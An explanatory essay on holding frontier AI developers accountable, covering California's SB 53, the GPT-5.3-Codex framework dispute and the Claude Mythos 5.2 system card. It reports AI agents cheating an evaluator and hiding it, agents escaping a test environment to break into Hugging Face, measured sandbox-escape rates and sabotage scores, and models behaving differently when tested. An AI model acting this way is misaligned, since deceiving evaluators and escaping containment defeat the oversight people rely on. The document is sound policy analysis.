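# Holding frontier AI developers to account without fixed standards

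## What accountability requires, and why frontier AI has no fixed standard

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The companies themselves say that the same models that write software and answer scientific questions could help someone build a biological weapon or run a large cyberattack, or could escape human control. Legislators, regulators and courts have begun to ask the companies to answer for how they handle these dangers. In older industries, an inspector can often compare a firm's conduct with a written standard, such as a limit on workers' exposure to a chemical. Frontier AI has no settled standard of that kind, so anyone who wants to hold a developer to account must compare its conduct with something else, such as its own promises or its competitors' practices.

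### The parts of an accountability relationship

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This is narrower than the common use of the word as general praise for open or responsible behaviour. Bovens was writing about public bodies in the European Union, but his definition fits companies too. A forum can be a journalist, a court, a parliament or an audit office. The consequences can be a fine or merely bad publicity, and somebody other than the forum may impose them. For example, an ombudsman usually cannot punish an agency, but a parliament that reads the ombudsman's findings can put pressure on the minister.

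Suppose a developer tests whether a new model can help a novice make a pathogen, decides the risk is acceptable and releases the model. If there is no forum, the developer can publish its results in a blog post that nobody is responsible for scrutinising. If it has no obligation to publish, it can do so only when the results are flattering. If it publishes a table of scores without a justification, readers won't know why it thought those scores were low enough. A forum that can't ask questions won't find out whether the testers tried hard to draw out what the model could do. If the forum asks questions but never reaches a judgement, it gives the developer no reason to think it did anything wrong. And if the forum finds the testing inadequate but the finding can have no consequences, the developer can carry on as before.

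Writers on AI have put most weight on that last element. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, holds that there is no accountability without a sanction. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, apply the point to written records of who approved a model's release. They argue that such a record makes a company answerable, but that accountability begins only when the company's explanation can lead to a correction, an institutional change or a penalty. Bovens is a little more lenient, since he requires only that consequences be possible and allows them to be informal. But he insists that transparency alone is not enough, because a company can publish a great deal without any particular forum examining it.

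A forum also needs standards to judge conduct against. Bovens considered legal accountability the least ambiguous type because courts work from detailed standards in statutes and precedents. The political scientist Johan Olsen, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, counted both formulating and applying standards as part of holding someone to account. A forum that deals with frontier AI often has to formulate its standards while applying them.

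### Three ways to write a rule

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts regulation by the stage of a firm's work at which the regulator steps in. Technology-based rules prescribe measures, such as installing certain equipment or following set steps. Performance-based rules prescribe results and leave the method to the firm. Management-based rules require the firm to study its own risks, write a plan for controlling them and, in most versions, carry out the plan, but prescribe neither measures nor results.

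Their clearest case is American meat inspection. Inspectors had long examined carcasses by sight and smell, which misses microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture told meat and poultry processors to check every stage of production for points where they could control a hazard, set their own limit for each point, monitor it and keep records. The department's inspectors could read the plan and the records, take samples, and penalise a firm whose plan fell short or whose meat was contaminated.

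In this analysis, the best type of rule depends on how easily the regulator can measure the harm (or a good proxy for it) and how much firms differ from one another and change over time. Rules about results suit harms that are easy to measure, while rules about the measures firms must take suit similar firms with stable technology. The argument for management-based regulation is strongest where measurement is difficult and firms differ or keep changing. Coglianese and Lazer describe its benefits only as potential. A firm may write a fine plan and skip the expensive parts, and people disagree about what good management is. The legal design also matters. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, for example, obliged firms to plan reductions but not to follow their plans or show them to the public.

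### Why the usual rules fit frontier AI badly

Frontier AI is a difficult case under that analysis. Coglianese and Crum (2025) point out in *Leashes, not guardrails* that a car's AI-assisted brakes can still be tested as brakes, but a general-purpose model has no single job to test it on. Prescribed measures can also fail to achieve their purpose. For example, a ban on using race as an input does little if the model infers race from postcodes.

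Changes in how AI models are trained have already outdated one of the simplest measures a rule could use. Early laws and proposals singled out models by the computing power used in pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a mass of data. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) found that nearly every major regulation then in force or in draft was based on the assumption that bigger pretraining runs were the main source of new capability, and that recent events had undermined this assumption. Developers had begun to get large gains from further training after that phase. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concluded from this that governments should regulate companies rather than individual models. A computing threshold only determines who a law covers, and rules about what those companies must do would have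 to keep up with changes in far more than one number.

A rule about results would need a trustworthy test of dangerous capability. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) described such testing as "more art than science". They worried mainly about elicitation, which uses better prompting, tools or a little further training to draw out abilities that a plain test misses. A legal limit on a test score would also do little if the tested system could tamper with the score. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it.

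Developers also know things that outsiders do not. Their staff learn which elicitation techniques work on their models, and they hold unpublished data about how well their safeguards perform. They can pay higher salaries than a public body can. A legislator who tried to write detailed rules today would have to guess or copy them from the regulated firms.

### Principles first, on one condition

*From Principles to Rules* made the early case for accepting the lack of fixed standards and starting with general duties. A principle might require frontier systems to be safe and secure, while a rule would specify exactly how to test them. Rules give firms certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but leave firms less certain and give the enforcer more work. Schuett and colleagues recommended that policymakers impose high-level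 principles, have regulators and independent third parties closely monitor how developers meet them, and urgently build up regulators' capacity. They expected the regime to become more rule-based as good practice emerged.

They did not want everything left vague. They thought reporting duties could be specific from the start, because the useful categories of information are fairly clear and companies have commercial reasons to hold information back. They thought security requirements should fall somewhere between vague and specific.

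The argument rests on seven stated assumptions. Several are easy to grant, for instance that the risks change fast and that large companies can live with legal uncertainty. Another is that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, which Schuett and colleagues concede could be a reason either to distrust developers with a loose principle or to expect them to game a tight rule. The most important assumption is that regulators know too little to write detailed rules but enough to judge whether a company's practices are adequate. Schuett and colleagues argue that judging a safety practice is much easier than specifying one, and that a regulator can borrow independent experts until it has its own. This is plausible, but the whole scheme then depends on the regulator's capacity, because a regulator that cannot assess what it receives in effect lets the developer decide what "safe"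 means.

Regulation can also move from rules to principles. Schuett and colleagues note that American nuclear regulation went roughly this way, starting with concrete rules written by in-house experts and later leaving more room for principles. They accept that a more rule-based approach might be better for AI if their assumptions are wrong.

### Four stand-ins for a standard

Until settled rules exist, a forum can compare a developer's conduct with four things.

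The most common standard is the developer's own promise. Most leading companies have published a safety framework, which states which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish one and comply with it. A forum can check whether a company has kept its promises without a theory of AI safety, but the company chooses the wording. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" around decisions as large as pausing development, and revisions that had weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification. Legal enforcement could make the wording vaguer, because it is easier to show that a company has broken a precise promise.

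A forum can instead ask for a safety case, in which the developer argues from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer has to persuade a reviewer, who looks for flaws in the argument and can reject it even if the developer has kept all its promises. The result therefore depends on the reviewer's competence.

Comparing companies with their peers is less demanding for the forum. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that took the best existing practice on every criterion would reach 54%. That figure helps counter the excuse that stronger commitments are impractical, because some competitor has already made each of them. But it is still barely half the maximum score,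 and weak practices across the industry make peer comparison a weak benchmark. Some companies also define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have released, so a lapse at one company can lead others to loosen their limits.

The remaining stand-in is reasonable care. After someone has been harmed, a court can ask what a careful developer would have done, which is the core question in negligence law. Nobody has to write the standard in advance, and the court can consider the facts of a real event. But the judgement comes after the harm, and some of the harms people fear from frontier AI may be irreversible. Long before the AI debate, Coglianese and Lazer observed that liability alone sometimes fails to make firms take enough care.

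### Keeping a promise and making a good one

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) separates two questions that public argument tends to confuse. A compliance review checks whether a company did what its framework says, while an adequacy review assesses whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough for the risk. A company that promised almost nothing can comply perfectly, and one that breaks a strict framework on one point might still run less risk than its rivals.

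Outsiders can rarely answer the compliance question, though it seems the easier of the two, because the people who apply the framework know far more than everyone else. Homewood and colleagues count directors and most employees among those who lack this knowledge. Vague wording makes both questions harder to answer. The scores from Stelling and colleagues resolve neither, because they record which commitments a company has put in writing, not how well it carries them out.

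Outsiders could establish little about whether companies kept the voluntary commitments they made in 2023 and 2024. In 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments from fifteen companies, on matters such as adversarial testing and the protection of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy and run); Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On the security of model weights the average was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. A zero does not prove a breach, because a company may have protected its weights and said nothing, and the White House had created no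 monitoring mechanism to check. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 sixteen companies, and later four more, promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The deadline for publication, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), was the Paris summit of February 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation group METR, listed twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the twenty signatories had not published one.

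### Different accounts for the regulator and the public

An organisation answers to several forums, each of which wants different information and applies different criteria. Bovens called this the "problem of many eyes". A regulator who has to decide whether a company's tests justified a release needs the methods, the detailed results, the failures and the security arrangements. Publishing all of that could help an attacker, and even sharing it with a reviewer carries some risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that arose through third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. In the most thorough arrangement they describe, key stakeholders receive the detailed findings in private and the public gets a summary report.

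Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a similar division for decisions about frontier systems. The supervisor would read the full record, while the public would learn that the record exists, who owned the decision, whether anyone challenged it beforehand and what happened afterwards. A company could withhold other content for a stated reason and a stated period, but could never conceal that the record exists.

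Most people cannot check a biosecurity test, even with the full results. They can stop buying a product, vote, or press a legislator to act, but to do so they need to understand what the company decided and whether someone competent examined it. Kun, drawing on research into audit tools, reports the view that sanctions depend on findings that a broad audience can follow. Where no regulator reads the full version, outsiders see only the public summary, whose contents the company chooses.

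## California's law and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In September 2025 California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, the first US state law specifically on frontier AI safety. Under the law, large developers write their own safety frameworks, and the state can seek penalties from developers that don't follow them. The law took effect in January 2026, and within weeks a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it. The dispute was over what one requirement in OpenAI's framework meant.

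### How California arrived at SB 53

The legislature had first passed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* quoted him the following month asking whether regulation should depend on the cost and computing behind a model or on its actual risks.

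Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and their June 2025 report set out an approach called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should implement the law, explains that legislators who act early may lock in rules that don't work, but those who wait may leave people exposed to serious dangers. It adds that companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so the state lets them design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies check what they say. SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification, because it requires no outside audit and developers can use their frameworks without an agency's approval.

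The bill met some resistance, though less than SB 1047 had. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee listed advocacy groups such as Encode Justice and the Secure AI Project as sponsors, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI also lobbied against the bill. Newsom called it a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

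New York soon followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. Like that law, it requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks, but it is stricter in places. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days, and a repeat violation carries a penalty of up to $3 million. The act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Developers' duties under the act are due to begin in January 2027.

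### What developers must do

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full text of the law in the policy database AGORA, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers or successful actions. A company that has trained such a model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers.

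The law's central requirement is that a developer "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. The developer must describe its approach to ten matters, but the law sets no minimum for any of them. They include its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its unreleased model weights and the risks of using its models internally.

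When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved and what else the developer did to follow its framework. A system card can serve as this report. The developer may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security or public safety, but it must describe the kind of material it removed, explain why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

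Developers send other information only to the state. A large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of its choice. Frontier developers of any size must also report critical safety incidents to the office, generally within 15 days of discovering them. The public cannot obtain the summaries or the incident reports through a records request. From January 2027, the office must give the legislature and the governor an anonymised, aggregated report on incidents each year.

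The law also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers may not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks either. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

A large developer that breaks its framework, makes a false statement, or fails to publish or report what the law requires can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. That maximum is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for counting as a large developer. The law does not define what counts as one violation, so a court would have to decide whether months of non-compliance are one violation or many. Only the attorney general can bring a case. The penalty clause does not cover smaller frontier developers,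 although they too must report incidents and avoid false statements.

California's law splits the role of what Bovens calls the forum among several parties. The public receives the framework and the transparency reports but cannot put questions to the company. The Office of Emergency Services receives the confidential summaries, but the law gives it no procedure for rejecting them. The attorney general can seek a penalty, and a court would then pass judgement.

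### The accusation against OpenAI

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. The company's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treats the model as "High" in cybersecurity, a rating OpenAI had not given to any earlier launch. Under OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI did not have definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but it applied the rating as a precaution because it could not rule out that level. The model had passed the warning thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests, including one in which it succeeded in 80% of simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for its predecessor.

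A model that is good at hacking creates two dangers. Someone outside the company could misuse it, or the model itself could act against the company, for instance by copying itself elsewhere or sabotaging research. OpenAI described at length its safeguards against misuse, which included training the model to refuse harmful requests, automatically monitoring conversations, and checking the identity of people who often used the model's riskier abilities.

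*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the accusation by the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. The group argued that the framework required special safeguards against a model's own deception, sabotage and concealed abilities once it reached High in cybersecurity, and that OpenAI appeared to have released GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

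OpenAI answered that the requirement had a second condition. In a note in the system card, the company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that any internal deployment of a model rated High in cybersecurity needed these safeguards, regardless of its autonomy. OpenAI wrote that it had meant to require them when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability and promised to make the condition more explicit in a future version of the framework.

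### Which reading is better?

OpenAI's interpretation makes sense as risk analysis. A model that can find a software flaw but loses track of a long plan is unlikely to break out of a company's systems and stay hidden. A developer could reasonably wait to add safeguards against that danger until a model can both find flaws and follow long plans. OpenAI also published its interpretation, which allowed critics to challenge it.

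OpenAI's interpretation is much weaker as a reading of the published text. OpenAI itself said that a reader could take the existing wording to require the safeguards on the basis of cyber capability alone. The extra condition appeared in the system card for the model that would otherwise have triggered the duty, and OpenAI wrote that it had only recently noticed the problem. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release.

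It is uncertain which reading a court would adopt. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, which would favour the Midas Project. But they also tend to read laws that impose penalties narrowly, which would help OpenAI. The good-faith exemption may matter less than it seems, because it covers false statements, not failures to follow a framework. If the framework required the safeguards, OpenAI's sincere belief that it didn't would not obviously excuse the company.

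Even if OpenAI is right about the wording, it must also be right that the model lacked long-range autonomy, and its evidence for that was thin. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust test or threshold for this ability and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, which measures how well a model completes command-line tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that the proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, supported its conclusion. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led public rankings of autonomous work.

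Other results in the system card are mixed. OpenAI took the model's performance in the simulated attacks as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making new findings after tens of hours of analysis. But it solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios set by the security company Irregular. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found little covert misbehaviour. When told to attempt sabotage tasks, however, the model scored an average of 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Those tasks were short, so they are weak evidence about long-range autonomy. But Apollo warned that gains of this size may weaken safety arguments that depend mainly on what a model cannot do, as OpenAI's did.

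OpenAI also assumed the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule that out, but assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy because it could not properly measure it. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cyber capability, it would have had to put the safeguards in place even on its own reading.

OpenAI also could not easily argue that it had met the requirement. It had been monitoring its employees' use of Codex models for five months and thought the results suggested a low tendency to misbehave. But the monitoring examined the models' actions only afterwards, and OpenAI acknowledged that it did not prevent harm well enough to meet the framework's standard for internal deployment. The case therefore depends on whether the requirement applied, and the Midas Project has the better argument on the published evidence.

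### What the attorney general has done

In February 2026 a representative of the attorney general's office told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. By early December the office had brought no public case over GPT-5.3-Codex. It may still be investigating, or it may have found the evidence too weak or had other priorities. Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, so the Midas Project has no way to force an answer.

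Attorney General Rob Bonta did sue OpenAI in November, but over a different matter. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The suit followed a formal investigation and a subpoena in September, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. CBS News's *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit claims public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law. Neither is a claim that OpenAI broke its safety framework, so the suit is unlikely to settle who decides what an ambiguous framework means.

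### The trouble with enforcing a company's own words

OpenAI ran into difficulty because its framework was worded fairly definitely. If the framework had promised only to "consider" further safeguards for models rated High in cybersecurity, the Midas Project would have had little basis for its complaint. The dispute gives other developers a reason to keep their wording vague.

Even a threshold that sounds definite needs someone to interpret it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research by AI. In November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because AI was doing research. METR's Ajeya Cotra read the report alongside the policy and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards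 Potential RSI in 2027*). In response, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised the company's own analysis of where it stood against its policy (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He also acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted much of METR's report, which makes the work harder for others to check.

A developer can also change the text of its framework. SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks every year and, if they make a material change, to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They don't need anyone's permission or have to announce the change before acting on it. In February, for example, OpenAI relied on the long-range autonomy condition to explain why GPT-5.3-Codex needed no further safeguards, and said it would later write the condition more clearly into its framework. Once it does,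 critics will no longer be able to raise the same objection against future models. If OpenAI calls the revision a clarification, it could argue that the change is not material and needs no justification. The Midas Project could answer that a change that determines whether a safeguard is compulsory is material in any ordinary sense of the word.

A developer that never breaks or weakens its framework may still have a poor one. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, complained to Nolan that SB 53 requires very little, since a company can adopt whatever plan it likes, change it when it wants, and comply by following it and not lying about it. The legislature more or less conceded this in the law's opening findings, where it wrote that it aimed to increase transparency and that collective safety would depend in part on developers taking due care.

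Supporters can reply that California never expected the first frameworks to be good enough. *Trust but Verify* describes the law's purpose as producing evidence for later policy to build on. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute gives this argument some support. Outsiders had struggled to tell whether companies kept their voluntary commitments of 2023, because the companies often published nothing relevant. In 2026 a small watchdog group compared OpenAI's framework with the model's system card and identified an apparent breach within days of the release. OpenAI then had to explain itself to the press, and it committed to clearer wording. It had published both kinds of document before SB 53, so this scrutiny was not entirely due to the law. But the law now requires OpenAI to keep publishing them, and a false statement in either could lead to a penalty.

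Publication has done less to produce consequences. OpenAI did not withdraw the model, and no authority has ruled on the complaint. OpenAI changed its position on regulation in August 2026, but that was a month after the Hugging Face intrusion. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company then asked California to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents, such as break-ins, during training and testing, and to strengthen security throughout development. A company could not escape either duty by rewriting its own framework.

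Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, which would find them harder to afford. OpenAI had used a similar argument against state regulation a year earlier. Kimura also accepted that increasingly capable models might need the protections. If California applied the new duties only to companies above the $500 million threshold, start-ups would avoid most of the cost as long as the threshold stayed the same.

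### The models that the threshold misses

All of these duties depend on the threshold of 10^26 operations. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took less computing than that to train, including some that had advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed to a clarification from Anthropic that the computing it counted included reinforcement learning. SB 53 counts that computing too, so these models fall outside its definition of a frontier model.

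This doesn't exempt Anthropic from the law, because a single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer. Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply to backslashN that the disclosure is consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more than 10^26 operations. The effect depends on whether a particular duty applies to the company or to the model.

| Duty under SB 53 | Who or what triggers it | Does it reach a covered company's smaller models? |
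|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | A large frontier developer | The framework only has to cover frontier models |
| Publish a transparency report | The release of a frontier model | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | An incident involving a frontier model | No, although the law encourages it |
| Send the state summaries of internal risk | A large frontier developer's use of its frontier models | No |
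| Make no false statement about following the framework | A large frontier developer | Possibly, if the framework covers them |
| Protect employees who report catastrophic dangers | A frontier developer | Yes |

A covered company could therefore release a very capable model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations without having to publish a transparency report on it. It might publish one anyway, as Anthropic and OpenAI have long done with their system cards, but the public would then depend on the voluntary practice that SB 53 was meant to replace. A company that trained all its models below the threshold would not be a frontier developer, regardless of its revenue or what its models could do.

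The threshold had a reasonable defence when legislators first adopted it. Transformer argued in 2024 that regulators needed an easy way to pick out the models that deserved a closer look, and that without one they would burden start-ups for little gain in safety. The most capable language models had consistently been those trained with the most computing power. Transformer proposed setting the threshold just above existing models, testing any model that crossed it, and raising it if the tests found nothing dangerous.

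Anthropic now wants to lower the training-compute threshold. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* that McCandlish described 10^26 FLOPs as a starting point Anthropic had accepted when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 the company has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he thought Anthropic trained its models more efficiently. He also said that relying on the higher figure alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation.

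A lower threshold would cover more models for a time. But if better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, developers could match today's 10^26-operation models with 10^25 operations in about two years, and the new threshold would be as outdated as the current one. Switching to another single measurement wouldn't solve the problem either. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives figures from Kaplan's reply. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, because reinforcement learning had improved the later ones. Kaplan preferred to combine tests of the finished model, tests of whether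 it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI contributes to building its successors. He also favored having independent evaluators inside the companies.

Those tests would follow the danger more closely, but they would make it harder for a developer to know before training whether the law will apply. A developer can estimate its computing in advance, but it learns a model's abilities only by building and testing it. The law requires California's Department of Technology to consider this problem when it recommends, by January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The department must also consider whether outsiders can verify that the law applies, which is difficult whether the test is computing or abilities. Companies usually keep their training figures secret, and McCandlish said that people had generally overestimated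 Anthropic's figures until the company published a correction.

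## What the public can learn from a safety report: Claude Mythos 5.2

California's law leaves much of the scrutiny of frontier models to whoever reads what the developers publish, and the longest document they publish about a new model is usually its system card. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model, with a single system card. Fable is for general customers and blocks high-risk requests in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations must apply to use it. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A patient reader can work out roughly what the card's main figures mean but has little way to judge whether that rating is right.

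### From the card to the headline

Anthropic's cards are long. The June 2026 card for Mythos 5 ran to 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, one of a series of reviews of new cards by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The 5.2 card follows the usual structure. It covers the model's training first, then the dangers named in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, mainly biological weapons, the automation of AI research and misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend). The remaining sections cover cybersecurity, safeguards against misuse, the model's conduct in alignment tests, and its welfare.

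A document like this can serve as the transparency report that California requires, and outside researchers can use it to compare one model with the last. A member of the public will probably read only the executive summary, and even that is hard to follow. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a model released in September, says in its summary that the model has "CB-1" but not "CB-2" capabilities, meaning that it could help make known chemical or biological weapons but not new ones. It adds that, by Anthropic's measures, AI has not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. A reader who doesn't know that such a doubling is a threshold in the company's safety framework won't see why that matters.

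Most people learn about a model from the announcement or the press. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with paragraphs about software, electronics and black holes, and its safety section comes after those on performance and science. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives many benchmark scores and two sentences on alignment, which report that the models did as well as or better than recent models on most alignment measures and that outside bodies had tested them. Kovacs (2026) did put one safety result in a headline, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*.

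### How Anthropic arrives at "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and updated by later cards, sets out the reasoning behind the rating, which doesn't come from any single test. The part on misalignment rests on eight claims. Roughly, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that the misbehaviour it knows about would do little harm, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and security would probably prevent a catastrophe from most of what remains. It also claims that it has considered the right dangers and that there is little risk that someone has deliberately engineered a misaligned model.

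The claim about severe hidden misalignment shows how much judgement goes into the rating. Anthropic calls misalignment that is both severe and present across most situations "very unlikely", and gives four grounds: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, the way it trained these particular models, and its alignment tests. Each ground alone makes the danger only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can make a stronger case, but much less so if they share a weakness. One possible weakness, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations, is that models recognise tests and behave differently in them.

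The card for Mythos 5.2 starts from the August argument and describes what has changed. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Anthropic found the new model better at covert action, which weakened two of the supporting claims. Anthropic kept the "low" rating because it thought its conclusions had more support than they needed. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with the rating, but he worries that a company that judges each small change separately may keep relying on an argument after it has stopped being credible.

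### What 3.1% measures

The figure behind the headline came from a test in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox and ran more than 1,800 scenarios in it, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials (such as passwords) or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

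If there were exactly 1,800 scenarios and both models faced all of them, Mythos 5.2 went outside in about 56 and Mythos 5 in about 700. That gap is too large to be due to chance. The gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5, which scored 3.3%, is only about four scenarios and could easily be due to chance.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files | Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk in the model's card |
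|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | June | 39% | Very low |
| Mythos 5.1 | Early September | 21% | Low |
| Opus 5.5 | Late September | 3.3% | Low |
| Mythos 5.2 | November | 3.1% | Low |

The headline about fewer escapes is accurate if Mythos 5.2 is compared with Mythos 5.1. But Opus 5.5, released seven weeks before Mythos 5.2, did almost exactly as well, so whatever caused the improvement was probably in place by September.

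The 3.1% figure comes from scenarios that Anthropic built to tempt the model, so it isn't the chance that a customer's agent will break out of its sandbox. The rate in normal use could be far lower, because ordinary work rarely offers both an impossible task and an easy way out. But companies run AI agents on enormous numbers of tasks, so even a very small rate could produce many incidents. The percentage also doesn't reflect how serious each escape was, or how the model behaved when it stayed inside. A model that tells the user it cannot finish has behaved much better than one that invents a result, but both are counted the same way.

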